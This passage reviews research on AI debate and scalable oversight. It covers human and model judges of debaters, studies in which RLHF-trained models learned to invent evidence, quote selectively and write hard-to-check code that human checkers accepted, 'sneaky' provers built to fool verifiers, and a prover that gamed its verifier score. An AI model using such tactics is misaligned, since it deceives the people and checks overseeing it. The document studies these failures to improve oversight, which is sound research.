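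Arcadia Alignment reached nearly the opposite conclusion about critics. In its selection experiments, a prompted critic improved proposer accuracy on code and Lean proofs, but choosing harsher critiques produced no measurable further improvement. The two studies conflict most sharply over the prompted critic, which helped in this one but not in the other.

The difference in optimization pressure could explain this, because only a proposer in training can keep searching for a fixed critic's weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment expects reinforcement learning to follow roughly the same curve of accuracy against win rate as selection, but to go further along it. Some of its curves with a critic show early downward bends. If these continued, a prompted critic would help early in training but become useless later.

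The prompts may also matter. Arcadia Alignment's critic was instructed never to concede, whereas the Honest Broker often conceded before training. A frozen critic that keeps approving wrong solutions gives the judge little help, and training may have taught the critic, among other things, to stop approving them. In that case, a prompt that forbids concessions would provide some of the same benefit without training. Kenton and colleagues do not specify which prompt they gave their frozen critics.

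The setups also differ in that Arcadia Alignment averaged each answer's score over fifty critiques when it left the critic unoptimized, whereas each solution in the training runs faced one critique, which the judge assessed eight times. Repeated assessments reduce the effect of the judge's inconsistency but don't help if the critique missed the error. A trained critic that finds the error more reliably would therefore matter more when there is only one critique.

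The evidence on both sides is thin. Kenton and colleagues devote one sentence to the frozen critics and show no training curves for them. Arcadia Alignment's null result was inconclusive. A better test would train one proposer against a frozen critic that never concedes and another against a critic that keeps learning, with the same learning rate and word limit. If the frozen critic helped at first and then stopped helping, greater optimization pressure would be the likely explanation. If it kept helping, the earlier failures probably came more from the particular critics than from freezing them.

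## What studies with human judges add

Models judged all the trained debaters described so far. People may resist some exploits that fool a model and fall for others, so those results may not hold for human judges. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tracked how accurately people judge as training makes the same debater stronger. The available evidence comes from people judging untrained debaters and from models trained to convince a checker without an opponent.

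### How people judged the debates of 2024

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through Pareto, an annotation platform, and kept 21 after a training phase and a test. They chose people who tended to agree with the other judges and explained their verdicts well. Selecting for correct verdicts would have required an answer key, and the method is meant for questions that don't have one. Over four weeks, the 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions about stories they couldn't read.

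The judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to accuracy. This surprised the researchers, because judges can use questions to steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

The human judges also had a fair idea of when they might be wrong. In debates without questions from the judge, they gave their answer at least 75% confidence in 65% of cases, and 94% of those answers were correct. If overall accuracy was 88%, they must have been right in about 77% of the remaining cases, so they were underconfident when their confidence was below 75%. The model judges were consistently overconfident.

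Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which a person chose the wrong answer and recorded the causes of each error, sometimes more than one. In 67% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly. In 26%, that debater had not properly answered its opponent, and in 25% the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. They conclude that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did.

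If the researchers are right, training debaters to find better quotations should help human judges too, as it seems to have helped model judges. But a wrong verdict that seems to result from a weak honest argument may equally result from a strong dishonest one. The researchers had the story and the answer key when they looked for the missing quotation, which makes the honest side's failure easy to spot.

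Consultancy errors usually had a different cause. In 74% of them, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer and quoting selectively. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in Michael and colleagues' earlier human consultancies to the same cause.

### Did people see debaters of different strengths?

The upward trend in the 2024 tournament came from model judges, but Khan and colleagues also ran a small test with human judges. They collected 519 verdicts on 32 new questions, using two debaters rated lower than the GPT-4-Turbo debater in the main experiment. People judged less accurately with both weaker debaters, which is consistent with the trend.

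| Debater | Elo rating from model judges | Accuracy of human judges in debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | 141 | 88% |
| Claude 2.1, best of 4 | 79 | Lower |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | −60 | About the same as with Claude 2.1 |

But the ratings don't predict the size of the differences. The largest gap, 139 points, is between the two weaker debaters and implies that Claude 2.1 would win 69% of their debates before a model judge. Yet people were about equally accurate with both. The researchers infer that people and models differ in what persuades them. Chance could also explain the mismatch. If the 519 verdicts were divided evenly between the two debaters and between debate and consultancy, each accuracy figure would rest on about 130 verdicts and have a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points.

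This check compares different base models, so it is weak evidence about optimization pressure. The preparatory experiments are a little more informative. In the first, people judged a GPT-4 debater with no selection, and later ones used best-of-4 and other methods. Across these experiments and the main one, accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%. Selection had no visible effect on accuracy, although the questions, prompts and word limits also changed between experiments.

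*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions two other results. Michael and colleagues found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4, which fits the idea that debaters need a certain level of skill before they help a judge. In 2024, Rein applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to models that debated about code before judges with no coding experience. This comes closest to the experiment one would want, and the findings were mostly negative, which should lower expectations somewhat. A negative finding could mean that the debaters learned to exploit the judges, which is the reversal that critics of debate fear, but it could also mean that the debaters failed to improve or that the judges couldn't follow the arguments.

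### People who start with the wrong belief

The judges in the story experiments had no prior opinion about why a character did something. Michael and colleagues list this as a limitation, because people often come to real disputes with firm views. Carro and colleagues tested people with firm views in 2026, using a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, which had no extra training.

The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. About half the judges began with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose between two more specific statements, read one debate about them and chose again. The debates used no hidden text or quotation tool, so the debaters' advantage was knowing more about the subject.

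Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, 38 of whom were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. In a group that size, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but these judges were still far less reliable than those who had verified quotations.

Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but their results are not evidence that it did. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, and their own test gives a p-value of 1.0 for that rise.

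The same debates had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is more promising for human supervisors than for weaker models. But the comparison is uneven, because these two models already answered most questions correctly before the debates and had much less room to improve than the human judges.

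### Training for approval without an opponent

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) studied how human checkers are affected when a model learns to win approval and no opponent argues against it. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer two-option QuALITY questions with a supporting argument, and another to write programs.

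The reward came from stand-ins for human approval, since asking people during training would have cost too much. For the stories, the researchers used one reward model that predicted people's general preferences between chatbot answers and another that predicted human verdicts on arguments from Khan and colleagues' project. A program earned reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

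The researchers then showed people outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question about a story, with the story in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
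|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved more outputs even though the models' own accuracy barely changed. They didn't check less carefully, since readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs.

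After training, the story model was better at inventing evidence, picking out misleading passages and keeping a false argument consistent. Before training, its false arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that people found hard to read, so they relied on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. People missed the errors in one such program, which passed only 27% of the full set of tests, but caught those in the earlier model's attempt, which passed 58%.

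Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that faults in the set-up had produced much of this behaviour. The training program cut each story to under 500 tokens, which left too little text to determine the answer in about 87% of cases, so the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward models weren't given the story, so their scores couldn't reflect whether an answer was right.

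They repeated the training for one of the three settings, the stories with general preferences, using a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of stagnating. When they kept the newer model but again cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't decline as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study.

This criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. The faulty set-up even helps us understand assigned-answer debate, because a debater told to defend a wrong answer also can't earn reward by being right. It can only become more convincing to a judge who hasn't read the story. Wen and colleagues show how well that can work on people when no program checks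 the quotations and no opponent replies.

### Training solutions to be easy to check

A model can also learn to help its checkers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model on grade-school mathematics with a verifier about a thousandth of its size. Each round of training had two stages:

1. The verifier learned from the answer key to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
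2. The large model, called the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it was supposed to be correct and convincing, and in the "sneaky" role it was supposed to be wrong and convincing.

The reward depended on V′, a solution's verifier score minus the average score for that problem and role. A solution with a positive V′ earned +V′ if its correctness matched its role and −V′ if it didn't. A solution with a zero or negative V′ earned −1. In the next round, the verifier also trained on the latest prover's solutions, so it learned to recognize tricks that had misled the previous verifier.

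The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They collected almost 16,000 verdicts from 75 people and excluded four people whose results were no better than chance. Over the rounds, people became more accurate and faster at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, those solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. When the researchers rewarded correctness alone, the model solved more problems, but people found its solutions much harder to judge.

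People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions, which suggests that flaws hidden well enough to fool a small model are harder for people to find too. This result comes from a pilot study of only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month. If practice improved their judgement, the true effect was larger than measured, and if they grew tired, it was smaller or absent.

The researchers also tried rewarding the prover for its verifier score alone, whether or not the solution was correct. Eventually the prover solved fewer than 20% of problems correctly while still scoring well. Retraining the verifier on those solutions generally delayed the next drop in accuracy, but the pilot found no significant change in how well people could judge the prover's solutions.

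These findings make it more plausible that training against a model judge affects human judges in the same direction as the model judge, for better or worse. But both the retrained verifier and the helpful role needed an answer key, and the judge saw one solution at a time, as in consultancy. Without an answer key, debate has to rely on the opposing debater to ensure that honest arguments are rewarded.

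### Which exploits would work on people?

The best-supported finding is that false or selective evidence can mislead people, as it did in both the consultancies and Wen and colleagues' experiment. A tool that checks quotations exposes invented ones, and it probably matters a great deal to human judges, since 13 of the 16 who answered Khan and colleagues' survey said they relied mostly on quotations. Selective quotation is harder to prevent, because the opposing debater has to find the omitted passage. People are also easier to mislead when work is hard to read and they fall back on quick tests, which matters for debates about code.

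People may reward tone and length. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long-winded, though no opponent was there to object. Khan and colleagues tested debates with arguments of about 100 words and of more than 300, and human accuracy stayed within its usual range. Both sides wrote at the same length, however, so the test can't show whether judges would favor a debater who wrote more than the opponent.

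It is less clear how much people favor answers in a certain position, because Khan and colleagues call this preference minimal in one place and similar to GPT-4-Turbo's in another. They are clearer that people don't share the models' overconfidence, so a developer could set aside a person's low-confidence verdicts more safely than a model's.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. In Khan and colleagues' data, combining up to six people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to at least 95%, but this would not correct for a trick that fools nearly everyone. Recchia also co-authored *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

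Nobody appears to have tested people on the tactics that critics and proposers learned in the recent reinforcement-learning runs, such as emotive attacks on correct solutions or remarks written as if by the judge. People might find capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" flaws ridiculous, but they might also be unable to tell a false objection to a hard proof from a valid one. Researchers could test this by showing people transcripts from early and late in those runs and comparing how often they reach the right verdict, which would require no new training.
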